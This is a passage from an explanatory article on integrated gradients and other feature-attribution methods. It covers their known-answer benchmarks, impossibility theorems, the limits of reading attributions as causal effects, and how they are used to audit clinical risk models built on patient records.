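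The 2018 result is therefore no longer good evidence that integrated gradients describes networks inaccurately. Retraining measures how much information the removed pixels carry about the label, so it tests whether attributions are faithful to the data rather than to the model. Researchers still use it to compare methods, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* advises on how to do so more cautiously. An auditor examining the network in use has more reason to run deletion tests without retraining. These tests are better run with several kinds of replacement pixels, because an effect that appears with only one kind may come from the replacement itself.

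### Molecules with a known answer

The most informative tests use networks whose reasoning is known. *WOMBAT*, released in October 2026, provides the 14 hand-built molecular networks mentioned earlier. Matuszek and colleagues designed each one as a circuit of logical conditions. The network receives each atom's element and its number of attached hydrogens. Whether one atom sends a message to another depends on the sender, the receiver and the bond between them. The message is the product of three numbers, so it vanishes if any of the three fails its condition. Each atom then adds up its incoming messages and subtracts a threshold. For example, a nitrogen atom checks whether it has single bonds to at least four carbon atoms by computing

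ReLU(number of such carbons − 3)

which is 1 for four carbons and 0 for fewer. Later layers combine simple conditions like this into larger patterns.

The patterns come from a catalogue of 4,860 chemical substructures. Matuszek and colleagues left out rings, because networks of this type can't detect them in general. They tested each network on more than five million molecules that lacked its pattern. These included near misses that shared at least half of the pattern's chemical fingerprint, a standard list of local structures.

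In a molecule that contains the pattern, only the atoms that belong to it matter. An all-zero baseline is also appropriate, because an atom whose numbers are all zero can't send or receive messages and so behaves as if it were absent. A wrong attribution therefore can't be due to a shortcut in the network or a baseline that carries information.

To score a method, Matuszek and colleagues added up the absolute attributions of each atom's features. They then calculated the probability that a random atom from the pattern ranks above a random atom outside it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They tried two final steps for each network. One takes the largest signal from any atom, and the other is a smooth version of the logical "or". These are the average scores over the 14 patterns:

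| Method | Largest signal | Smooth "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley values, estimated by sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Feature value times gradient | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| GNNExplainer, a method made for graph networks | 0.534 | 0.536 |

With the largest-signal step, only one copy of the pattern gets credit when a molecule contains two, much as only one test got credit with the kidney score max(a, b). The smooth step fixes this for integrated gradients, but it causes saturation, so multiplying each feature's value by its gradient gives every atom zero.

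With the smooth step, integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 patterns. Sampled Shapley values, tested on at most 100 molecules per pattern, did so for only two patterns, though they improved with more samples.

### Where integrated gradients fails on WOMBAT

The failure rate of about 15% mentioned earlier was for a pattern that includes a nitrogen atom with two short carbon chains. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in 964 of 1,137 molecules. In one failure, the nitrogen had an extra carbon neighbour outside the pattern, and that carbon got more credit than some atoms inside the pattern. The network has separate circuits for nitrogens with three and four carbon neighbours, and it finds the pattern whether or not the extra carbon is there. As in the earlier example, the carbon affects the output only when it is partly present. The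 average score for this pattern was still 0.992, so a high average can hide frequent small errors.

Redundant computation causes more widespread errors. Matuszek and colleagues built two networks to detect a carbon atom that has one hydrogen, a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to another atom. The original network uses one layer of messages, and integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 test molecules. The other network has six layers, four of which only pass the findings along after checking that each atom has a neighbour. Every atom in these molecules does, so the check doesn't change the predictions, but it makes the signal depend on neighbouring atoms while they are only partly present. Integrated gradients therefore gives those atoms some of the credit, and it ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of molecules, although its average score was still 0.97.

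As with the two-drug models, this doesn't violate implementation invariance, because the two networks agree only on real inputs.

Matuszek and colleagues also built a more conventional network, which detects molecules that contain both fluorine and a carbon–oxygen double bond. It made no errors on about a million molecules. Integrated gradients scored only 0.708 and didn't rank the atoms perfectly in any of 9,999 molecules. One reason is that the network represents both oxygen and the baseline internally as a list of zeros, so the oxygen gets an attribution of zero. Whether this is an error depends on what counts as removing an atom, which one has to decide even when one knows every weight. Setting the oxygen's input to zero doesn't change the prediction, but cutting the atom out of the molecule would.

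Matuszek and colleagues warn against using their networks to declare one method better than another, since hand-set weights may not resemble trained ones. Their score checks only how the attributions rank the atoms, so it can't detect attributions that have the wrong size or sign.

### Planting a shortcut

To test attributions on a trained network, researchers can plant a feature in the data, make it determine the label, confirm that the network's predictions follow it, and check whether it gets the highest attribution. Bastings and colleagues, for example, planted artificial words. Their results depended heavily on whether integrated gradients was applied to the logit or the probability, so a planted feature can reveal a poor choice of settings as well as a poor method.

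*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to name only one of them. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and neither method's heatmap looked like the one it produced for a network with random weights. Guided backpropagation thus passed a test it had failed on ordinary photographs. A likely reason is that many photographs have only one prominent object, so trained and random networks can both produce heatmaps with the same outline.

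An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a particular shortcut can plant a similar one and test whether the attribution method detects it. For a clinical risk model, the auditor could add a meaningless code to the records of most patients who died, train a copy of the model on that data, and check whether the code gets a high attribution. The planted feature should resemble the suspected one, because a method that detects a bright square in an image may miss a faint texture. Its value must also differ from the baseline, or integrated gradients will give it zero attribution. Since the network may use other features alongside the planted one, the test can't show whether their attributions are right.

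### Comparing methods on image networks

Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Rankings of the methods on a common benchmark also vary.

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* compares 11 methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with six measures and three widely used networks. The table gives the average rank of five methods, where 1 is best. Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap from one of the network's last layers.

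| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 5.7 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over noisy copies | 5.0 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 6.3 | 4.3 | 7.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.5 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.8 | 8.7 | 8.2 |

Integrated gradients ranks in the middle on all three networks, and averaging it over noisy copies of the image helps each time. Guided backpropagation ranks first on ResNet-50 but last on ViT-Base. ViT-Base and CLIP don't use ReLUs, so on those networks guided backpropagation is little more than a plain gradient.

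The measures also disagree. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM is the best of the 11 methods when the test inserts the highest-ranked pixels into a blank image, and the worst when it deletes them from the original. Two of the six measures have identical values in every row, so the average rank counts the same result twice. None of the measures uses a known answer, so a good rank doesn't prove that a method identifies what the network relies on. For an audit, a planted-feature test on a copy of the hospital's own model would be more informative than a method's rank on photographs.

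## Does an attribution show what would happen if a feature changed?

An attribution can be positive even when raising the feature would lower the model's output. For example, the one-feature model f(x) = 5x − 4x² outputs 0 at a baseline of x = 0 and 1 at an input of x = 1, so by completeness the attribution to x is +1. But the slope at the input is −3, so a small increase in x lowers the output. The output peaks at about 1.56 when x = 0.625 and then falls, and the attribution reflects only the net rise from baseline to input.

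Here is what happens if x changes from 1 to some other value:

| New value of x | Output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.66 | −0.34 |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |

The attribution gives the right answer for the first row, where x returns to its baseline value, but someone who used it to predict the effect of halving x would get the direction wrong.

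Both low and high levels of blood potassium are dangerous. Suppose a risk model adds (k − 4.2)² to the logit, where k is the potassium level in mmol/L, and the baseline patient has a normal level of 4.2. One patient has a level of 2.4 and another has 6.0. Potassium gets an attribution of 3.24 for both, yet raising the level by 1 would lower the first patient's logit by 2.6 and raise the second's by 4.6. The attribution doesn't show which direction of change would lower a patient's risk. A doctor knows this for potassium, but may not know it for a less familiar feature, such as the abundance of a gut microbe.

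### Three models with the same attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that no way of reading attributions solves this problem in general. They treat the reader's inference as a hypothesis test. The reader applies some rule, which may involve chance, to the attributions to decide between two claims about how the model behaves near a particular patient. For example, the claims might be "raising this feature slightly raises the output" and "raising it slightly lowers the output".

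Two probabilities measure how good the rule is: the probability of answering "raises" when that is true, and the probability of answering "lowers" when that is true. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. A reader who ignores the attributions and answers "raises" 70% of the time gets 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1. Guessing at any other rate gives the same total. By the theorem, no rule can get a total above 1 if the attribution method is complete and linear, as integrated gradients and Shapley values are.

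The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the models under consideration must include functions flexible enough that their behaviour near the patient doesn't determine their behaviour elsewhere, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. Second, the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the reader is asking about, so that the function can behave differently between that neighbourhood and the baseline.

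The idea of the proof is to alter the model away from the patient until the attribution comes out the same. Suppose the patient's feature has the value 1, the baseline is 0, and the reader asks about values from 0.9 to 1.1. Here are three models that depend on this feature alone. Each outputs 0 at the baseline and follows a straight line from there to its value at 0.9:

| Behaviour near the patient | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Attribution |
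|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.7 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Falling | 1.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |

By completeness, the attribution is 1 in every row, because the output always rises from 0 to 1. Any rule based on the attribution must therefore treat the three models alike. If the rule gives the answer "raises" with probability q, it is right with probability q for the rising model and 1 − q for the falling one, and these probabilities add up to 1. Using the prediction as well doesn't help, because it is also the same for all three models.

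Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, linearity requires each feature's attribution to be the same as if its function were the whole model. One can then change the shape of a single function without changing the others.

An auditor may want to know whether a model ignores a feature that it should ignore, at least for patients like this one. The auditor can't tell from the attribution of 1 whether the model ignores small changes in the feature or responds strongly to them.

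This can also happen in models without kinks. The opening example is a smooth polynomial, and the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope for every input between 0.625 and 1, which is 37.5% of the range from 0 to 1.

### What trained networks do

A worst-case theorem does not show how ordinary networks behave, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attributions for trained networks correctly indicated how each network responded to changes in its input. For most tasks, the results were close to chance.

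Plain gradients sometimes did better, which is not very surprising because a gradient measures the response to a small change. In the opening example, it gives the right sign. It may still be useless for a large change, as on the flat stretches of a model's output that led Sundararajan and colleagues to reject it.

Other experiments found closer agreement, although they tested different things. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied two language models in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. The models judged ethical dilemmas, with or without a suggestion that the person telling the story was in the wrong. The researchers trained a small module to edit a model's internal activations at every token, so that the model would respond as if someone had added or removed the suggestion. They used integrated gradients to divide credit for the module's success among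 the edits, then removed single edits and measured the effect.

The median rank correlation between attributions and measured effects was 0.58 for one model and 0.68 for the other. Ranking edits by size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53. Each correlation covered ten edits, five with the largest attributions and five picked at random. This mixture probably gives a higher correlation than edits of middling importance would. Removing an edit also returns it to its baseline value of zero, which is the kind of change attributions should be most informative about.

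*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It describes an experiment that shifted each input by one standard deviation and measured the average effect on a network's predictions. The effects correlated strongly with gradient-based attributions, and the correlation was stronger when the data followed linear rules.

An attribution can predict the effect of a change much more accurately when the method is adapted to that change. *FlyHack* (2026) compares attributions with the measured effect of altering each connection in a model of the fly's visual system. When a simple gradient approximation estimated the effect of switching a connection off, but the experiment replaced the connection with an average value, the rank correlation was only 0.126. Adapting the approximation to the replacement raised the correlation to 0.872. Integrated gradients also improved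 when the path matched the change, though by less.

For a patient record, one can choose a baseline that represents the change of interest. If the baseline differs from the patient's record only in potassium, integrated gradients attributes exactly the change in output to potassium. But running the model on both records and subtracting the outputs gives the same number without computing any gradients.

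### How far does the theorem reach?

The theorem concerns what a user can infer in the worst case. It doesn't imply that every attribution misleads, and it doesn't contradict the axioms. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proving that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim. Integrated gradients does satisfy completeness and linearity, but these properties don't justify inferring from an attribution what would happen if a feature changed.

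The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because each feature's slope, its coefficient, is the same everywhere. Dividing a feature's attribution by the feature's value minus its baseline value gives that coefficient. The division is necessary even for linear models, because the sign of the attribution depends on the baseline.

For smooth models, a limit on how fast the slopes change also helps. Let L again be the fastest rate at which the gradient changes. The attribution of feature i divided by xᵢ − xᵢ′ is the average slope for that feature along the line from the baseline to the patient. It follows from the formula for integrated gradients that

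|slope at the patient − average slope| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖ / 2

If the average slope is further from zero than the right-hand side, the slope at the patient must have the same sign. For the earlier logit 2a + b + ab, with input (1, 2) and baseline (0, 0), L is 1 and the distance is 2.24. The average slope for a is 3, so the slope at the patient must lie between 1.9 and 4.1, and it is 4. In the one-feature example, L is 8 and the distance is 1, so the slope could be anywhere from −3 to 5. In a ReLU network, the slopes jump at the kinks, so no finite L exists.

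The theorem doesn't apply to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for explaining language models, because the method is neither complete nor linear. It learns scores by comparing parts of the model with one another, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and the sum of the scores has no meaning. Falling outside the theorem doesn't show that its scores predict the effect of a change.

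Impossibility results also exist for much simpler models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for single features can't represent even very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for scores given to groups, while the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues has no positive counterpart.

The most direct reply to the theorem is that attributions should not be used to predict what would happen if a feature changed. In the opening example, +1 correctly answers a different question, "Why is the output 1 rather than 0?" This defence is sound, but it rules out much of what readers use attributions for. Sarpong and Commey say that confusing attributions with the effects of changing a feature is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings, and a doctor looking at a list of risk factors could easily make that mistake.

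### When does an explanation add anything to the prediction?

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what a user can learn about a model's predictions for other patients from the explanation of one patient's prediction. The user starts with a set of models that might be in use, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. That patient's prediction rules out some of these models, and the explanation may rule out more.

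An explanation is *informative* if it also rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other patients. Ruling out a few models isn't enough, because the remaining ones may still be able to produce every pattern that was possible before. Whether an explanation is informative therefore depends on what the user already knows about the model:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
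|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | A function with limits on its slopes and on how fast they change, or a polynomial of limited degree with limited coefficients |
| Shapley values | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |

A user who knows a linear model's gradient and one of its predictions can work out the whole model. But if the model can have wiggles too small to matter for any prediction, the gradient at a point could be almost anything, and the user learns nothing from it. The proof changes the function in a small region around the patient, which changes the gradient there but not the predictions for the sampled patients.

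The paper treats integrated gradients only as a variant of the gradient, but a similar argument applies to integrated gradients itself. The method uses the network's slopes only along the line from the baseline to the patient. If the features are continuous, a random sample of other patients almost never contains anyone exactly on that line. Changing a differentiable function inside a thin tube around the line can therefore produce any attributions that completeness allows, without changing the prediction for anyone in the sample.

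Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem. Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results for gradients and Shapley values hold for any finite number of explanations, because one can alter a sufficiently flexible function around each patient separately. Averaging attributions over a thousand patients therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate description of the model.

However, these results assume that the user needs certainty, and so may rule out a model only if it is strictly incompatible with the explanation, no matter how contrived the model is. Training doesn't produce arbitrary functions, and an explanation might make some kinds of behaviour much less likely without excluding them. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on probability to future work. They also reject the conclusion that explanations are wrong or useless, since people can use them to explore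 data and find bugs, where an occasional mistake does little harm. They object to high-stakes uses where the reader expects a reliable conclusion.

### Ask the model instead

To find out how a model responds to a change in a feature, one can change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and show that it can outperform more complex attribution methods once the user has stated a precise question.

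The number of model runs needed depends on how general the question is. Two runs are enough to test one change for one patient, but a claim about all patients in some range calls for a random sample. For example, an auditor might want to estimate the share of patients for whom a higher potassium level raises the score. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, a sample of about 18,400 patients is enough to estimate that share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. For a margin of five points, about 740 patients are enough.

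In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues combine such queries with attributions. Their example is a model that predicts chronic heart disease. When they varied only one patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age rose. But when they plotted the Shapley values for age among the 50 most similar patients, the values rose with age. From that plot, a doctor would probably conclude that the model would predict a lower risk if this patient were younger.

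The plot misled because it showed only the share of the prediction assigned to age, while a change in age can also alter the shares of other features. Integrated gradients can produce the same pattern. Let a be the number of decades by which a patient is older than 40, and let b be 1 for patients on a certain drug and 0 for others. Suppose the score is 2a − 3ab, and the baseline is a 40-year-old who doesn't take the drug:

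| Patient on the drug | Score | Attribution of age | Attribution of drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 50 | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Aged 60 | −2 | 1 | −3 |

Raising age by ten years lowers the score by 1, even though the attribution of age rises by 0.5, because the attribution of the drug falls by 1.5.

This can't happen in an additive model, where each feature's attribution depends only on its own value. Each patient's attribution then gives one point on the model's curve for that feature, and plotting the attributions for many patients traces the curve. Clinical networks are seldom additive, but they may be nearly additive among similar patients.

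The proposed *explanation card* lets the doctor check whether the plot shows how age affects the prediction. For every patient in the group of 50, the software varies the age and records how the prediction changes. It then draws the largest and smallest changes as a band around the plot. If the band is narrow, the doctor can read the plot as the approximate effect of age. If it is wide, the card carries a warning against that reading. Günther and colleagues argue that the provider should supply this information, since the user usually can't know how complicated the model is.

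Querying also has limits, because the user must choose which changes to test, and a model with 46 features allows a great many combinations. Changing one value can also create an impossible patient, such as one with severe kidney failure on one test and healthy kidneys on another, and the network's response to such a record may be arbitrary. Attributions can help the user decide what to test. Im and colleagues used attributions to form the hypothesis that the models stored the suggestion's influence partly at whitespace and punctuation, then tested this by replacing the original models' activations at those places.

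### Changing the record is different from treating the patient

Even a perfect account of how the model responds doesn't tell a doctor how the patient would respond. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 200 of them severely ill, and a drug that lowers the risk of death for everyone. Doctors give it mainly to those who need it most:

| Patients | Number | Risk of death | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
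| Severely ill, on the drug | 180 | 30% | 54 |
| Severely ill, not on the drug | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Mildly ill, on the drug | 40 | 2.5% | 1 |
| Mildly ill, not on the drug | 760 | 5% | 38 |

Of the 220 patients on the drug, 55 (25%) die. Of the other 780, 46 (5.9%) die. A model trained on data that records who takes the drug but not who is severely ill will learn these two risks. With an untreated patient as the baseline, the drug's attribution for a treated patient is +19 percentage points. Deleting the drug from the patient's record and rerunning the model also lowers the predicted risk by 19 points. Both results describe the model correctly. But if the hospital stopped the drug for all 220 patients, the expected number of deaths among them would rise from 55 to 74.

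Adding severity to the model would fix this example. The drug would then get −10 points, its true effect, when a severely ill patient who received it is compared with one who did not. In practice, doctors choose treatments for many reasons, some of which are never recorded. Finding out whether a model includes the reasons that matter requires knowledge of the hospital, because no calculation on the network can show it. Variants such as *Causal Integrated Gradients* follow causal paths among the features, so their results depend on having the right paths. When only one feature differs from the baseline, the direct part of its attribution is the same as in ordinary integrated gradients.

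A model can also rely on a feature that has no connection to the disease. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues call such a feature a *suppressor* in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026). In their example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading.

Suppose normal pressure rises by 0.5 mmHg per year and the logit is 0.02 × (pressure − 0.5 × age). For the 70-year-old with a pressure of 150, compared with the 50-year-old with 120, integrated gradients attributes 0.6 to pressure and −0.2 to age. Age seems protective, although it has no relation to the disease. Raising only the recorded age by ten years would lower the logit by 0.1. If the patient actually aged ten years, however, the rise in normal pressure would add 5 mmHg to the reading, and the logit would stay the same.

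Haufe and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients and most other popular methods can't reliably do what people use them for, because they give credit to features with no statistical link to the outcome. This is a serious fault for someone studying the disease, but an attribution of zero for age would be worse for someone auditing the model, because a typing error in a patient's age would change the score.

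Their argument affects how an auditor should interpret a non-zero attribution for a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be treating men and women differently for no good reason, or it may be adjusting a laboratory value whose normal range differs between them. The attribution is the same in both cases, so the auditor has to find out what produces it.

Similarly, if a model predicts a serious infection partly from a symptom such as high body temperature, cooling the patient will lower the predicted risk without treating the infection. Haufe and colleagues therefore consider it irresponsible to recommend a change for a patient because it improves the model's output. They cite the search for medications to adjust in intensive care as a case where people do this.

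## How is it used to audit risk models built on patient records?

Integrated gradients helps auditors decide where to look for faults in a model. A patient's record may have hundreds of entries spread over years, but auditors must judge the model as a whole. They therefore have to sum and average the attributions several times, and each round can hide a fault.

### The steps of an audit

A reasonable audit goes as follows:

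1. Choose the output, usually the logit for an outcome within a fixed time, and a baseline that suits the question.
2. Compute attributions for patients whose records played no part in training, and check that each patient's attributions have the right sum.
3. Add up the attributions over the dimensions of each code's embedding, so that every entry in the record has one number.
4. Combine the entries for the same code or test over time.
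5. Summarise over patients, first for everyone and then for groups, such as women or people with public insurance.
6. Compare the list with known risk factors, and mark any feature that a clinician can't explain or that might give away the outcome.
7. Test each marked feature by changing it in the records and running the model again. If necessary, retrain the model without it.

Suppose a model predicts death within three years. The baseline has a logit of −2, or a risk of 12%, and a patient has a logit of 0.4, or 60%. After step 3, the patient's record looks like this:

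| Entry | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Heart failure, January | 0.3 |
| Heart failure, June | 0.2 |
| Type 2 diabetes | −0.1 |
| Lung cancer | 0.9 |
| Referral to palliative care | 1.1 |

The attributions sum to 2.4, as they should. The largest belongs to the referral, which doctors make when they already expect the patient to die. The model's prediction therefore partly reflects their judgement. This is a serious fault if the hospital wants to use the model to find patients who need a referral.

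To test this, the auditor deletes the referral and runs the model again. The logit might fall by only 0.6 instead of 1.1, because the cancer entry carries some of the same information. The auditor then deletes the referral code from every record and measures how much accuracy drops. If the model predicts well only for patients whose doctors have already referred them, it fails the audit.

### Four recent models

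Four studies from 2025 and 2026 carried out parts of this procedure. Rao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *A transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality*, used a transformer called TRisk to predict death within three years among people with heart failure. TRisk processes a patient's diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures in order. They had records of 403,534 patients in England and tested the model on 99,382 of them, from separate practices. They measured the C-index, the probability that a model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients dies first. TRisk scored 0.845, and an adapted version of an established risk score reached 0.728. The records lacked some of the established score's usual inputs, which may have lowered its C-index. After further training on US hospital data, TRisk scored 0.802 on US patients.

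In *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* (2025), Zheng, Khan and colleagues trained a transformer on the diagnoses and medications of US veterans. They tested it on 987,693 other veterans, of whom 1,300 had pancreatic cancer. For cancer within three years, the model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a patient who gets the disease above one who doesn't, was 0.822. Among the 1,000 patients with the highest predicted risk, the cancer was 115 times as common as expected from age and sex alone.

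In *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, Kotula, Martin and colleagues (2025) predicted which patients on hospital wards would die or be transferred to intensive care within 24 hours. They trained six recurrent networks, which process data one time step at a time, on 284,302 patients in Chicago and tested them on 248,055 in Wisconsin. Five of the networks used medical terms from doctors' notes as well as measurements, but all six had an AUROC between 0.859 and 0.870, so the notes hardly helped.

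The fourth study, *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* (Mamandipoor, Krause and colleagues, 2026), used data from patients' first 12 hours in intensive care to predict whether they would later need kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis. The data came from MIMIC-IV and included 62,804 stays up to 2019, of which 2,129 led to the treatment. A recurrent network reached an AUROC of 0.951 on test patients from that period and 0.944 on patients admitted from 2020 to 2022.

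### From thousands of attributions to one list

Each study combined its attributions in a different way:

| Study | Over time | Over patients | Among the top features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Highest value among repeated entries | Average | Cardiac arrest, cancer that has spread to the lung |
| Zheng and colleagues | No sum | How often a code is in the top 10% of a record, relative to how often it occurs | High blood pressure, diabetes, the drug lisinopril |
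| Kotula and colleagues | Sum | Sum, multiplied by a weight for rarity | "Nothing by mouth", chemotherapy, dialysis |
| Mamandipoor and colleagues | Absolute value of the sum over 12 hours | Average | Anion gap, creatinine, ionised calcium |

These choices can change the order of the features. Suppose a patient had three laboratory tests, each done twice:

| | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
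| First attribution | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.25 |
| Second attribution | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.25 |
| Highest value | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.25 |
| Sum | 0 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Absolute value of the sum | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Test A gets 0, 0.3 or 0.6, and it can come first, second or last. Only the plain sum preserves completeness.

Taking the highest value favours codes that appear often. If a code's attributions were pure noise, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a single entry would average 0, but the highest of ten would average 0.15. An illness that doctors record at every visit can therefore look harmful merely because it has more entries. The rule also hides protective effects, since a single positive entry is enough to make it ignore all the negative ones.

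Counting how often a code is in the top 10% ignores the size of its attribution. An attribution of 0.01 may be enough to put a code in the top 10% in a healthy person's record, while 0.5 may not be enough in a very sick person's record.

Kotula and colleagues multiply each term's total attribution by log(N/n), where N is the number of hospital stays (5,000 in their study) and n is the number in which the term occurs. A term with a total of 10 that occurs in 10 stays scores 62, while a term with a total of 50 that occurs in half the stays scores 35. A term that occurs in every stay scores zero, however strongly the model relies on it. Their software also carries terms forward from earlier notes, so one mention can count at many later time steps, which gives long stays more influence.

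When attributions are averaged as absolute values, a feature that raises predicted risk for some patients and lowers it for others can still rank high, but the reader can't see the direction. It helps to report the average attribution alongside the average absolute attribution. A large gap between their magnitudes means the feature's effect differs in direction between patients, which is a reason to examine groups of patients separately.

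### Do known risk factors vindicate a model?

Rao and colleagues report that TRisk identified established risk factors, which they take as a sign of face validity. Cancers and liver failure, which they call underappreciated risk factors, also had high attributions. Seven of the ten highest entries were the same in England and the United States. This is some evidence that the list doesn't just reflect English record-keeping, but the best US version of the model started from the English one, so the lists may not be independent.

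However, it is hard to see what list would have counted against the model, because familiar entries were taken as confirmation that it works and unfamiliar ones as discoveries. Recovering known risk factors makes a model plausible, but a model with a serious fault can also recover them. The networks from the 1990s had almost certainly learned to treat asthma as protective in pneumonia patients, yet they must also have learned that old age is dangerous, or they would not have predicted so well.

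The discoveries need testing as well. Most conditions got lower attributions the longer ago they first appeared in the record, but cancers kept positive ones even after ten years. Rao and colleagues suggest that the cancer or its treatment does lasting damage. The pattern may instead come from how they summarised the attributions. They grouped patients by the *first* entry for a condition but used the *highest* attribution among all its entries. If a patient has lung cancer entries from eleven years ago and last month, the patient is placed in the group with the earliest first entries, but the attribution may come from last month's entry. Deleting the recent cancer entries and running the model again would separate the two explanations.

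The pancreatic cancer study shows how easily a ranked list of features can support opposite interpretations. Zheng and colleagues mention that the diabetes drug metformin has been linked to a *lower* risk of this cancer. But when metformin ranked fifth among the medications, they read it as a sign of diabetes, which raises the risk. They are probably right, but the ranking can't confirm it because it doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the predicted risk. They also note that studies have linked omeprazole, a stomach drug, to a higher risk, but it isn't in the top ten. They do warn that integrated gradients measures each feature in the context of the others and doesn't isolate its effect.

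An auditor can make the comparison stricter by first writing down the expected results, including the sign of each major risk factor's attribution and a few features whose attributions should be near zero. A wrong sign or a large attribution for an irrelevant feature would then count against the model.

### Entries that give the answer away

The best test in these studies checked, without using attributions, whether a model relied only on obvious warning signs. Records from the months before a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer often contain such signs, including jaundice, so Zheng and colleagues deleted the last three months before each diagnosis and retrained the model. It became less accurate but still reached the AUROC of 0.822 given above. The model could have failed this test, because its score would have fallen much further if it had relied only on the obvious signs.

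But their list of important codes comes from the model trained without those three months, while they recommend that hospitals use one trained on all or most of the record. The obvious signs may dominate the second model's attributions. They also computed the attributions on the training data, where a network's predictions may partly reflect memorized patients. An audit should test the model that the hospital will run, using patients who weren't in its training data.

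Kotula and colleagues likewise explained a network that few hospitals would choose. They picked the simplest network that used notes because it was the easiest to explain. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare outcomes, was 0.158, the lowest of the six networks. The best network scored 0.208, and the one without notes scored 0.199.

One of its top terms was "nothing by mouth", an order doctors give before many procedures and for patients too ill to swallow safely. The outcome was also usually a doctor's decision, since 9,200 patients in Wisconsin were moved to intensive care and 2,760 died in hospital. If staff often write the order while preparing a transfer, the model is detecting a decision they have already made, and its alert comes too late to help.

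Kotula and colleagues present the list as a proof of concept for showing doctors relevant terms, and they report no follow-up test. An auditor could check how long before each transfer a term on the list first appeared. The auditor could also delete that term from the records and rerun the network to see how many alerts depend on it.

A feature that gives away the outcome can also look medically sensible. Mamandipoor and colleagues removed stays in which kidney replacement therapy began within the first 12 hours, but their main text doesn't mention removing patients who were already on long-term dialysis on admission. These patients need dialysis every few days, so it is easy to predict that they will have it again. They also tend to have high creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The high attribution of creatinine could therefore mean that the network predicts new kidney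 failure, or only that it detects long-standing kidney failure. Measuring the network's accuracy without the long-term dialysis patients would show which explanation is right.

### Inputs that stand for something else

An attribution describes the input the network receives, which may itself be another model's output. In the kidney study, staff had measured lactate in fewer than 4% of hours. Mamandipoor and colleagues estimated the missing values of lactate and 17 other laboratory variables with separate decision-tree models. The inputs to these models included vital signs, medications and ventilator settings, as well as the patient's race and insurance status.

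An attribution to lactate therefore combines a few real measurements with many estimates. Insurance status could affect the predicted need for dialysis through those estimates even if its own attribution were zero. Integrated gradients can't trace this effect back to insurance status, because the slope of a decision tree's output is zero almost everywhere. The auditor would have to change the insurance status in the original record, re-estimate the laboratory values and rerun the network.

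Administrative features raise a similar problem. In *Dynamic predictions of postoperative complications*, Shickel, Loftus and colleagues (2023) used data from 67,481 operations at a university hospital in Florida to predict nine complications after surgery. The patient's ZIP code and the scheduled operating room each ranked among the ten most influential features for five of the nine, including sepsis and death in hospital. The surgeon's identity ranked in the top ten for four.

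Shickel and colleagues describe the lists as consistent with medical knowledge, and some of these features make sense. For example, they explain that wound complications depend mainly on the type of surgery and how contaminated the wound is, and that the operating room partly reflects both. But a ZIP code can stand for income, race or distance from the hospital, and an operating room may stand for a different type of surgery next year if the hospital rearranges its schedule.

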